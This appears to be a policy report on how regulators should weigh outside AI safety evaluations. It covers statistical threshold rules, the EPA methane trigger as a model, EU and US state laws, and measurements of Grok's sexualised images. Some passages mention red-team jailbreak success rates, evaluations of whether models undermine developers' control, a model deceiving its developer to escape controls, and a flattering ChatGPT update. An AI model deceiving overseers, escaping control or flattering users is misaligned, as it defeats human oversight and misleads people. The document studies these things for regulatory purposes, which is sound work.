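The two groups have found 58 flaws between them, so about 42 remain. If the second group had copied six of the shared flaws from the first, the estimated total without those six would be 40 × 24 ÷ 6, or 160. Copying therefore makes a system look safer than it is. The method also assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true, so the real total is probably higher.

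Crowds are best at finding rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a laboratory that sends 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of seeing it. Users who hold 10 million conversations a day will see it about ten times a day. Crowds also notice things that nobody thought to test. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had looked good in its tests. Users quickly found it excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

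### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* appeared in September 2026, soon after leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. It considers how to make the results useful. The statement "independent experts had full access" means only that the experts had a chance to look, though it sounds like a finding of safety. What their access reveals depends on what they tested, how hard they tried and what they are allowed to report.

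Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It calls for evaluators to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims. Developers seem to accept part of this. OpenAI has said that the most useful reports specify which claim the test was designed to check and the evidence that the result is valid.

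Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the company's control of them, in training, in tests and in internal use. If Apollo gets access to only one part of one model's training, a clean result will support conclusions about that part and little else. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

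Still, some claims cannot be checked without access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. CCDH's claim, by contrast, could be tested with ordinary accounts.

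### Remedies and the objections to them

Pre-registration is the most direct response to selective publication. Testers record their requests, scoring rule and number of runs before they start, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is. A regulator can then see how many tests were run as well as how many found a problem. A fixed plan could miss attacks that good attackers would improvise, so testers can explore freely first, then register the attack that worked and measure its success on fresh requests. A registry could keep the plan sealed until the tests are over to avoid warning the developer.

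Regulators shouldn't ignore findings just because nobody registered them in advance, since a student who discovers a dangerous flaw by accident couldn't have done so. Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, notes that calls for "evidence-based policy" have delayed regulation before, in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels.

Pooled funding would weaken the link between an evaluator and the company it tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits, so that developers couldn't pick lenient ones. But the fees would be opt-in, so a company that disliked its results might leave. Accreditation could also shut out small groups, as rules requiring expensive equipment do in Louisiana. According to the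 proposal itself, partisan influence on federal agencies is growing, and it could affect this one too.

Some evaluators refuse industry money instead. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses money from frontier AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such groups need other donors, who may have their own views about AI, and neither arrangement changes who controls access.

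Publishing transcripts would let anyone check a test, but would also expose dangerous instructions and the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the wider problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each hold private information that the other needs. One compromise is a secure computing environment that gives each side only the information it needs.

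Legal protection would help outside evaluators who have no contract with the developer. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues describe how AI companies' policies and their enforcement can obstruct outside evaluation, and propose alternatives. Useful tests often break the rules set for ordinary users. CCDH's researchers had to lie about their age and pretend to plan murders, and a company could reasonably ban a user for doing so. The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but only for embedded evaluators, who need it less than outsiders do, such as a student with a free account.

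To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a law could protect from lawsuits only testers who keep full records, avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and report dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing them. The developer would need a deadline for its reply, or it could delay publication indefinitely. Companies would also have to restore accounts they closed over good-faith tests, because protection from lawsuits is of little use to a tester who has lost access.

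## How strong a finding must be before a regulator acts

Even if evaluators report honestly and in full, a regulator will have to act on findings that may be wrong. It can't wait for certainty, because people may come to harm in the meantime. How sure it needs to be before taking a step depends on the burden the step would impose and how much harm it would prevent.

### The threshold rule

Let *C* be the cost of a step, *L* the loss that the step would avert if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. The regulator incurs *C* either way and averts *L* with probability *p*, so the step is worth taking on average when *pL* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

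*p* > *C* / *L*

*C* should include the costs to the developer and its customers as well as the regulator's own. *L* is only the part of the loss that this step would avert, which may be much less than the whole. A public warning, for example, protects only the people who read it and act on it.

Each step has its own threshold, and together they form a ladder. The figures below are invented, and each row counts only what the step adds to the ones above it:

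| Step | Cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for data | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Retest the system | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Warn the public | $6 million | $30 million | 20% |
| Restrict the system | $40 million | $80 million | 50% |

The thresholds rise because the costs rise faster than the benefits. A restriction averts 16 times as much loss as a data request but costs 800 times as much. The first two steps prevent harm only indirectly, because a developer will often fix a fault once a regulator has asked about it or confirmed it.

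### Updating on a report

The likelihood ratio determines how much a report changes the probability that a danger is real. It is the probability of the report if the danger is real, divided by the probability of the report if it is not. If an outside group would publish such a report 60% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 6.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

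new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before the report, the regulator thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a certain dangerous fault. The report has a ratio of 6. The regulator then runs its own test, which also finds the fault and has a ratio of 5:

- Before the report: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
- After the report: 0.111 × 6 = 0.667, which is a probability of 40%
- After the retest: 0.667 × 5 = 3.33, which is a probability of about 77%

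At 40%, the report justifies a data request, a retest and probably a warning, but not a restriction. Restricting the system at that point would cost $40 million and avert an average of $32 million in harm. At 77%, the same restriction would avert an average of about $62 million, so it would be worth the cost.

The original 10% was already above the 5% threshold for a retest, so a regulator with unlimited staff would have tested the model without waiting for a report. In practice, a regulator has to choose which models to test, and the report gives this one higher priority. By the figures above, a retest is worth about $1 million more than it costs at a probability of 10% and about $7 million more at 40%.

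The retest could also find nothing. If it detects a real fault 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 16% of the time (which gives the ratio of 5), a clean result has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.84, or about 0.24. That would lower the probability from 40% to about 14%. The regulator should then withdraw any warning it has issued, though it might still want one more test.

Estimating the ratio is the hard part. Quality grades help a little, because better-checked findings should have higher ratios. The regulator must also allow for tests that nobody published. In the earlier example of 20 teams testing the same system, the ratio for "at least one team raised an alarm" was only about 1.6. Such a report would raise a probability of 10% to 15%, which is too low for a warning.

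### Reports that share a test set or a grader

Suppose a second outside group reports the same fault, and its report would also have a ratio of 6 on its own. Multiplying the odds by 6 again gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, which is high enough for a restriction without a retest.

This is correct only if the two reports could go wrong independently. Once the regulator has the first report, the right ratio for the second is:

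probability of the second report if the danger is real, given the first report ÷ probability of the second report if the danger is not real, given the first report

If both groups used the same requests and the same grader, a mistake in the first report will probably recur in the second. A grader that counts refusals as harmful because they mention bombs will do so for both groups. If the second group would repeat the finding 95% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, the ratio of those two figures is about 1.06, and the second report raises the probability that the danger is real from 40% to only 41%.

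News stories about a report add no evidence to it. A second report that reuses the first one's requests and grader still rules out some errors, such as a copying mistake or an unlucky run. It is stronger evidence if it reuses only one of them. For example, if the second group reuses the requests but has experts grade the answers, a faulty grader becomes an unlikely explanation, though the requests may still be badly chosen. CAISI and SaferAI used different tasks when they found that GLM-5.2 didn't refuse hacking work, so their results come closer to being two independent findings.

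The same problem can affect the regulator's retest. The ratio of 5 is based on the regulator writing fresh requests and using a grader it has checked itself. The regulator should still copy the outsider's conditions, such as the product and the number of attempts, but if it also reuses the outsider's requests and grader, it is mostly repeating the first test.

### Objections to the rule

The probabilities are guesses, but the decision often doesn't depend on their exact values. With a ratio of 6, the report justifies a retest for any starting probability above about 0.9%, and a restriction only for one above about 14%. Someone who starts at 2% and someone who starts at 12% should therefore both want a retest and no restriction yet. If one of them starts at 20% instead, they will disagree about the restriction, and the calculation will show why. A regulator can also record its estimates and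 check them later. If only one in ten of the suspected faults it rated at 40% turns out to be real, it should lower its ratios.

Catastrophic losses are a more serious difficulty, because the threshold falls towards zero as *L* grows. If restricting a model would cost $40 million and might avert a loss of $80 billion, the restriction seems justified even when the probability of that loss is only 0.05%, and almost any rumour would be enough to meet that threshold.

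*p* and *L* have to refer to the same event. The 40% in the example is the chance that the fault exists, and most real faults never lead to a catastrophe. Suppose this fault, if real, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $80 billion loss unless the regulator restricts the model. That adds $8 million to the average loss averted and lowers the threshold from 50% to about 45%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds $80 million, the threshold falls to 25%, and the outside report is enough for a restriction without a retest. Disagreements about restricting AI models may be mainly about this probability, which no test of a model measures directly.

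A regulator should be willing to act on much weaker evidence before an open-weight release than after it, because the release can't be reversed. Before the release, a month's delay might cost $4 million and avert $80 million of loss, which would justify the delay at any probability above 5%. After the release, thousands of people may have copies of the model. An order to withdraw it might then cost $40 million and avert only $10 million of loss, so no probability would be high enough to justify it. The difference is smaller for a closed model, because the developer can still change or withdraw it after release.

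Companies also object that they can't plan around a probability that an official estimates privately. This is a good reason to do the calculation once for each type of finding and publish the result as a trigger, a stated condition under which a finding obliges or permits the regulator to take a given step. Developers can then see in advance what will happen if an outsider reports a certain result. But a fixed threshold treats two nearly identical findings differently if they fall on opposite sides of it, and developers may aim to land just below it. The regulator also needs some freedom to act on an obviously serious danger that no trigger covers.

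Finally, false alarms use up staff and trust. If a regulator retested every system with at least a 5% chance of a fault, up to 19 of every 20 retests would find nothing. A regulator that gets 200 reports a year and can do only 20 retests must set a higher bar than 5% and take the most valuable cases first. The regulator can also include trust in the formula. If false warnings lead half the public to ignore the next one, a warning averts $15 million instead of $30 million, and its threshold doubles from 20% to 40%.

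### The EPA's Super Emitter Program

The EPA built a trigger of this kind for methane. The oil and gas industry is the largest industrial source of methane in the United States, and over 20 years the gas traps 83 times as much heat as carbon dioxide, according to the Department of Justice's *Response of Federal Respondents in Opposition to Applications for Stay* (2024). Aircraft and satellites can now spot large leaks that the operators have not reported. The agency created the programme in a rule it published in March 2024, and EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* describes how it works:

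1. An outside party applies to the EPA for certification. It must use remote-sensing technology that the agency has approved, such as satellites, aircraft or mobile monitors.
2. If it detects a release of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour at or near an oil or gas facility, it can notify the EPA within 15 days.
3. The EPA checks that the notification is complete and looks for errors. Unless it finds information that is inaccurate "to a reasonable degree of certainty", it must send the notification to the operator and publish it without the operator's name.
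4. The operator has five days to start an investigation and 15 days to report what it found. It must repair the leak if certain EPA standards cover it.
5. The EPA publishes the operator's reply and name. If no reply arrives in time, it intends to publish the name that it reasonably believes is correct.

The programme has separate requirements for how large a danger is and how certain it is that the danger exists. The limit of 100 kilograms an hour excludes leaks too small to justify action, while certification, approved equipment and the agency's check make it likely that a reported leak is real. A notification leads only to an investigation and a report, which are among the milder regulatory responses, so the evidence doesn't have to be strong enough for a fine.

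Trade groups including GPA Midstream (2024) argued in a court brief that the EPA had failed to justify the threshold. Companies also told the Supreme Court that the agency had exceeded its authority by creating a process for certified outsiders to submit data. The Department of Justice called this claim "plainly meritless" and pointed out that nobody had raised it in the lower court as a reason to suspend the rule.

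The threshold rule offers one way to justify the limit. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000 and ends a leak of 100 kilograms of methane an hour ten days early. That prevents 24 tonnes of emissions, which would do $48,000 of harm at $2,000 a tonne. The investigation would be worthwhile if the chance of finding such a leak was above about 4%, and after a detection by approved equipment the chance should be well above that.

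The weak point of this procedure is delay. The outside party has up to 15 days to report a leak, the EPA then needs time to check the report, and the operator has five more days to start investigating. Even if the EPA forwards the notification at once, 20 days can pass before the investigation starts. If the leak has stopped by then, the investigation can at best prevent another one.

The EPA ran into this and other problems, which it described in EPA's *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025):

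- A notification did not have to say who owned the site, and the certified parties left this out. EPA staff had to work it out themselves, which took a lot of time and risked blaming the wrong company.
- The agency had received relatively few notifications, but expected many more if it approved cheaper methods such as satellite sensors. It feared that information would be out of date by the time operators got it.
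- In January 2025, a notification went to a renewable fuel refinery in Bakersfield, California, a type of plant that the EPA had not meant to cover.
- The agency had no discretion to hold back a complete and accurate notification, even if the operator had already received one about the same leak.

For these reasons, the EPA postponed the programme until 22 January 2027. Critics replied that the agency had given no data to show that the programme was unworkable and had relied on speculation and isolated incidents. The EPA kept the delay in its *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025), citing its experience of running the programme. It also said it lacked the data to estimate how much the delay would affect emissions.

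The critics have a point, since most of these faults look fixable. The EPA could have required reporters to name the likely operator, narrowed the definition of a facility and given itself the power to drop duplicates. The official rules already use a 50-metre distance from the reported coordinates to help identify the operator, according to J. J. Keller's *What standards apply to super emitter events*.

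On 27 October 2026, the agency went further and proposed to abolish the programme. In a fact sheet, the EPA (2026) cites legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary, and says operators already get timely information about large leaks in other ways. The public will have at least 48 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, so the comment period can't end before mid-December. The programme is due to restart on 22 January unless the EPA completes the repeal or delays the programme again.

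New Mexico may adopt its own version, and the state's Environmental Improvement Board has scheduled a hearing for 1–8 December 2026. Sackett (2026) argues for it in *New Mexico Super Emitter Program Would Hold Oil & Gas Accountable*, on behalf of Earthworks, a campaign group. Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project linked 166 large plumes to 121 facilities in the state's part of the Permian Basin between January 2025 and April 2026. At facilities with permits, only 2% of the plumes matched an excess emissions report filed with the state. Among facilities that file monthly figures for vented and flared gas, 47% reported venting no gas in the month of the plume.

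Earthworks wants the rule to pass, and operators may not have noticed some of the unreported leaks or may not have had to report them. But 2% is so low that self-reporting is clearly missing most of these plumes. At six facilities, the group's own infrared footage also suggested that gas had been escaping for much longer than a single satellite pass could show. For leaks like those, even a slow notification could help.

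### What an AI trigger could borrow

The steps would transfer fairly easily to AI if the law gave a regulator the power to demand answers. An outsider would report a dangerous result, the regulator would check the report, and the developer would have a fixed time to investigate and reply. The regulator would face difficulties much like the EPA's. If a shopping app built on another company's model gives harmful advice, either company could be at fault, so the report should have to identify the product and, where possible, the model. The regulator should also be able to merge duplicate reports.

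Prompt notice matters at least as much for AI models as it does for methane, because a notice that takes a month may describe a version of the model that no longer exists. If that version is gone, the developer should have to rerun the test on the current one, as with CCDH's findings.

Certification fits AI less well than it fits methane monitoring. Few amateurs could measure methane from the air, since that takes an aircraft or a satellite, but finding a jailbreak takes only an account and some patience. A regulator could reserve the automatic deadline for findings that come from certified testers or that a second party has repeated, and treat all other reports as leads. The EPA similarly lets anyone send it information about a leak without going through the programme.

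Finding an AI equivalent of the threshold of 100 kilograms an hour is harder. In its study of 15 closed models, Cisco proposed two numerical triggers and recommended that developers publish attack success rates for each of five types of multi-turn attack. The proposals are for organisations deciding whether to deploy a model, but a regulator could adopt them.

One option is to manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. This would flag eight of the 15 models. Five did worse in the multi-turn test: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The other three, all from Amazon's Nova family, did worse in the single-turn test.

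The rule is good at finding models that a single score would misrepresent, but it is a poor sign of danger because it ignores how high the rates are. It would not flag a model if 60% of attacks succeeded in both tests, yet it flags Nova 2 Lite, which has the lowest multi-turn rate of all. A simpler rule that flagged any model with a multi-turn rate above 20% would flag seven of the same eight models, all but Nova 2 Lite, and would also flag the model that fails both tests.

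Some models are also close enough to the line that chance could determine whether they are flagged. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 rates of 3.6% and 16.2%, a gap of about 12.6 points. Assuming the model faced the average number of multi-turn attacks, about 466, the 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly 9 to 16 points, so a repeat test could put it over the line. Grading adds more uncertainty, because Cisco took the verdicts from an existing dataset and does not say how much of the grading was automated. A gap could therefore partly reflect different grading in the two tests.

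These weaknesses are tolerable if a flag leads only to a review by a person, which takes few resources, but not if it leads straight to a ban. Even for reviews, a trigger that flags more than half the models does little to help a small agency choose where to start.

Cisco's other trigger compares a new release with the previous one. It covers the three attack methods and the three types of content (such as impersonation and hate speech) with the highest success rates. If any of these six rates rises by more than three percentage points, the organisation could hold the release for review. Cisco chose three points because the widest 95% margin of error on any model's overall single-turn rate was plus or minus 2.11 points.

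That margin comes from all 2,006 prompts. The margin on a difference between two releases would be just under three points, so a three-point trigger is about right for the full set. Each of the six categories has fewer prompts, so its rate is noisier. Suppose a category has 200 prompts and a true success rate of 28%. If each release were tested on a fresh sample of prompts, an unchanged model would show a rise of more than three points about a quarter of the time. With six such categories, at least one would set off the trigger about 80% of the time if they were independent. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce the noise, but requiring a larger rise in small categories would be safer.

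| Trigger | What sets it off | What follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Emitter Program | A certified party measures at least 100 kg of methane an hour | The operator investigates and reports within 15 days | The EPA has to identify the operator and can't drop duplicates |
| Cisco's gap rule | Single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points | A person reviews the model before deployment | It ignores how high the rates are |
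| Cisco's release check | The rate in one of six weak areas rises by more than 3 points | The organisation may hold the release | Chance can easily set it off in small samples |

A better AI trigger would be based on the level of harm and allow for sampling error. For instance, a regulator could require an explanation whenever the whole 95% interval for a harm rate is above 5%, for specified types of request and a specified number of attempts. The university's result in the earlier example, 18 harmful answers out of 200, has an interval of about 5% to 13%, so it would just qualify. Under the methane programme's timetable, the developer would then have 15 days to explain why its own test had found 2%.

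## What the law provides and what has followed from outside findings

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the American states sets a deadline, like the one in the EPA's Super Emitter Program, for a developer to explain why an outsider's result differs from its own. An outsider can still get a finding to an authority with the power to act, but the authority can usually ignore it, and the developer has to answer only if the authority asks.

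### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The panel has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. It may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk.

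Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, but the procedure for issuing an alert is more demanding. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex (2025), an online copy of EU legislation. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It may also include information the panel gathered on its own initiative (ai-act-law.eu), so the panel could presumably rely on a university's test.

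The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Under Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), it "may exercise the powers" the Act gives it to assess the matter. The European Commission's *Recital 163* goes a little further and describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and create no duties of their own.

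Article 89 also gives companies that build products on someone else's model, called "downstream providers", the right to complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act. The complaint must state the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for alleging a breach. If a company measured a harm rate of 9% where the developer reported 2%, the gap would not by itself break any provision. The company would have to connect it to a specific duty, such as the duty of the most capable models' developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A university that only tests models is not a downstream provider, so it would have to send its result to the panel or the AI Office, with no guarantee that either would act on it.

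If the Commission does take up a matter, its powers resemble the ladder of steps in the threshold rule:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It can demand access through the API or by other means, including the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
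3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

A developer that refuses a request from the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to respond therefore begins with the Commission's request rather than an outsider's report.

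Article 92 is probably the most useful of these powers when results conflict. It lets the Commission order a retest that could settle the dispute and choose a tester who produced neither original result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and they include any available reports from these evaluators in the model report they send to the AI Office. A conflicting result from one of them should therefore reach the regulator without anyone having to complain. But the developer appoints these evaluators, and the code doesn't require signatories to pass on results from anyone else.

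### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report such incidents, normally within 15 days. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

A test result would rarely count as a critical safety incident. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But this last category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, which is how outside evaluators usually find it.

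SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. An outside finding could be evidence that a developer made such a statement. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly measured 2% would not break it just because a university later measured 9%.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. An outsider who finds such an incident and tells the developer might trigger a report, but measuring a higher harm rate than the developer did would not.

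Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Charnock and colleagues quote the section on audits, which calls for an "independent audit of compliance". The auditor therefore checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law, and need not retest the model or decide which of two harm rates is right.

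The Illinois law could still have some effect on conflicting results. It requires developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer promised in its framework to investigate every credible outside finding within 30 days, an auditor could check whether it had done so, but a developer can avoid this check by leaving the promise out.

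Consumer-protection law is older and broader than any of these. It generally forbids companies from deceiving customers, so a state can treat a published safety claim like any other claim about a product. An outside test could help show that the claim was false, and it would be much stronger evidence of deception if the company had seen the result and kept making the claim.

California has used this approach against OpenAI, though over incidents rather than a conflicting test. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled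 and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

| Route | Who can start it | What it can lead to | Must the developer answer a conflicting result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Demands for documents, an official evaluation, restrictions | Only if the Commission asks |
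| EU complaint | A company that builds on the model | The same | Only if the Commission asks |
| EU code of practice | A developer that has signed it | A report from an outside evaluator in the AI Office's files | No, but the AI Office should see the result |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, for a critical safety incident | A review by the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, for a critical safety incident | A report to the state within 72 hours | No |
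| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires | A published summary of the audit | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| Consumer-protection law | Usually a state attorney general | A subpoena, a lawsuit, penalties | Only in reply to a subpoena or lawsuit |

None of these laws restricts what outsiders may publish, whereas Louisiana's law on community air data appears to. Their weakness is that a regulator can receive a well-supported finding and never ask the developer about it.

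### How often anyone acts on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026, offers the best evidence on what has happened so far. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Some came from universities and evaluation organisations and some from government institutes, so the study covers both independent results and one kind of official result. The researchers narrowed down the findings in stages:

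| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

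The study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The count therefore excludes any flaws that developers fixed without publicly documenting the fix or crediting the finding.

Developers have reasons to fix flaws quietly. A public description of the fix may help attackers to get round it, and crediting an outsider amounts to admitting that the company's own tests missed something. A developer may also fix a whole class of weaknesses in its next model without listing every paper that described one. If developers privately fixed a share *f* of the 154 findings, then:

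share of significant findings without a fix = 154 × (1 − *f*) / 179

If developers made no private fixes, 86% of the significant findings led to no fix. That share falls to 65% if they privately fixed a quarter of the 154, to 43% if they fixed half, and to 22% if they fixed three-quarters. Most of the significant findings led to a fix only if developers privately fixed at least 65 of the 154. No public evidence shows how many they fixed privately, so outsiders can't tell whether developers ignored the findings, and the 86% is weak evidence that they did.

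The sample may also overrepresent unfixed flaws. An evaluator that works with a developer may report a flaw privately and never publish it if the developer fixes it in time. And companies had only a few months to respond to findings from summer 2026 before the study came out.

The Belfer study could also understate the share of findings without a working fix, because a documented fix may not work. Britain's AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If five of the study's 25 documented responses had failed, the share would be 89% before allowing for private fixes.

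The study also found some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. Private fixes by developers would not change these figures, although they might explain why a regulator saw no need to act. Timing probably explains more, because regulators had hardly any binding powers over these models for most of the period studied. The panel's power to issue alerts dates from August 2026, when the study's data end, and the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. The single binding action is therefore a useful baseline for judging the new laws, but it isn't evidence that they have failed.

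The Belfer study concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, checking and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper has also argued for more outside access in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which he co-wrote, so this conclusion is unsurprising from him. But a duty to reply in public would be useful even to someone who suspects that most of the 154 flaws have been fixed, because the replies would show whether they have.

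Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should have to respond to evaluators who work inside it. The developer would make one senior employee formally accountable for its response. It would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan, and report its progress periodically. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that failed. A regulator could require the same kind of response to an outsider's finding once someone else had confirmed it.

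### The Grok images

In January 2026, a company and several authorities responded to outside evidence within days. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network X, where users can publicly ask it to alter photographs. Starting in late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

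X had already published official assessments of its risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, even if that rating was never about it, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The official result was reassuring partly because X had left out Grok, which later caused the trouble.

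Outsiders could measure the problem without the company's help because Grok posted its images publicly. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, published the first large count on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the method. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering them by content, and used a Google Gemini model to judge whether each showed a person in minimal clothing and how old the person looked.

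Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images. One model found the images that contained women, the other judged whether those images were sexual, and people then checked a selection. CCDH, the campaign group that tested chatbots for "Killer Apps", took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to the 4.6 million that Grok had made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

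| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |

If the samples were random, chance could move each of these figures by about one percentage point at most, so it doesn't explain the differences. Some of the differences arise because the studies measured different things. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Counting only women would lower his figure from 53% to about 43%, close to the 41% from Conger and colleagues. The match may be partly coincidence, since his sample mostly came from before the surge. If the same 81% applied to CCDH's images, its figure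 would fall from 65% to 53%. The remaining gap may come from CCDH's broader definition, which included swimwear, and from Conger and colleagues' deliberately conservative method.

The three groups knew less about their graders' errors than about the effects of chance. Bouchaud checked 100 images himself and found the same proportions as the model, but 100 images are too few to distinguish a true rate of 45% from one of 60%. None of the three groups published their grader's sensitivity and specificity in their main accounts, so nobody can correct these figures with the method that works for other AI graders.

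Other estimates measured different things. One researcher calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, as Indicator reports. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual images in the part of Grok's output that it observed, and called its estimate conservative. CCDH did not examine the original photos or prompts, or try to determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its 3 million images include some that raise no issue of consent, such as pictures that people made of themselves.

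The estimate for children needs particular care because it depends on few images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, which scales up as follows:

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women and girls in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size. Chance can't explain the difference between 30 and 101, but the two samples covered different dates and used different definitions. Bouchaud also looked only among images that the Gemini model had marked as showing someone aged 18 or under, so his count would miss any child the model classified as an adult.

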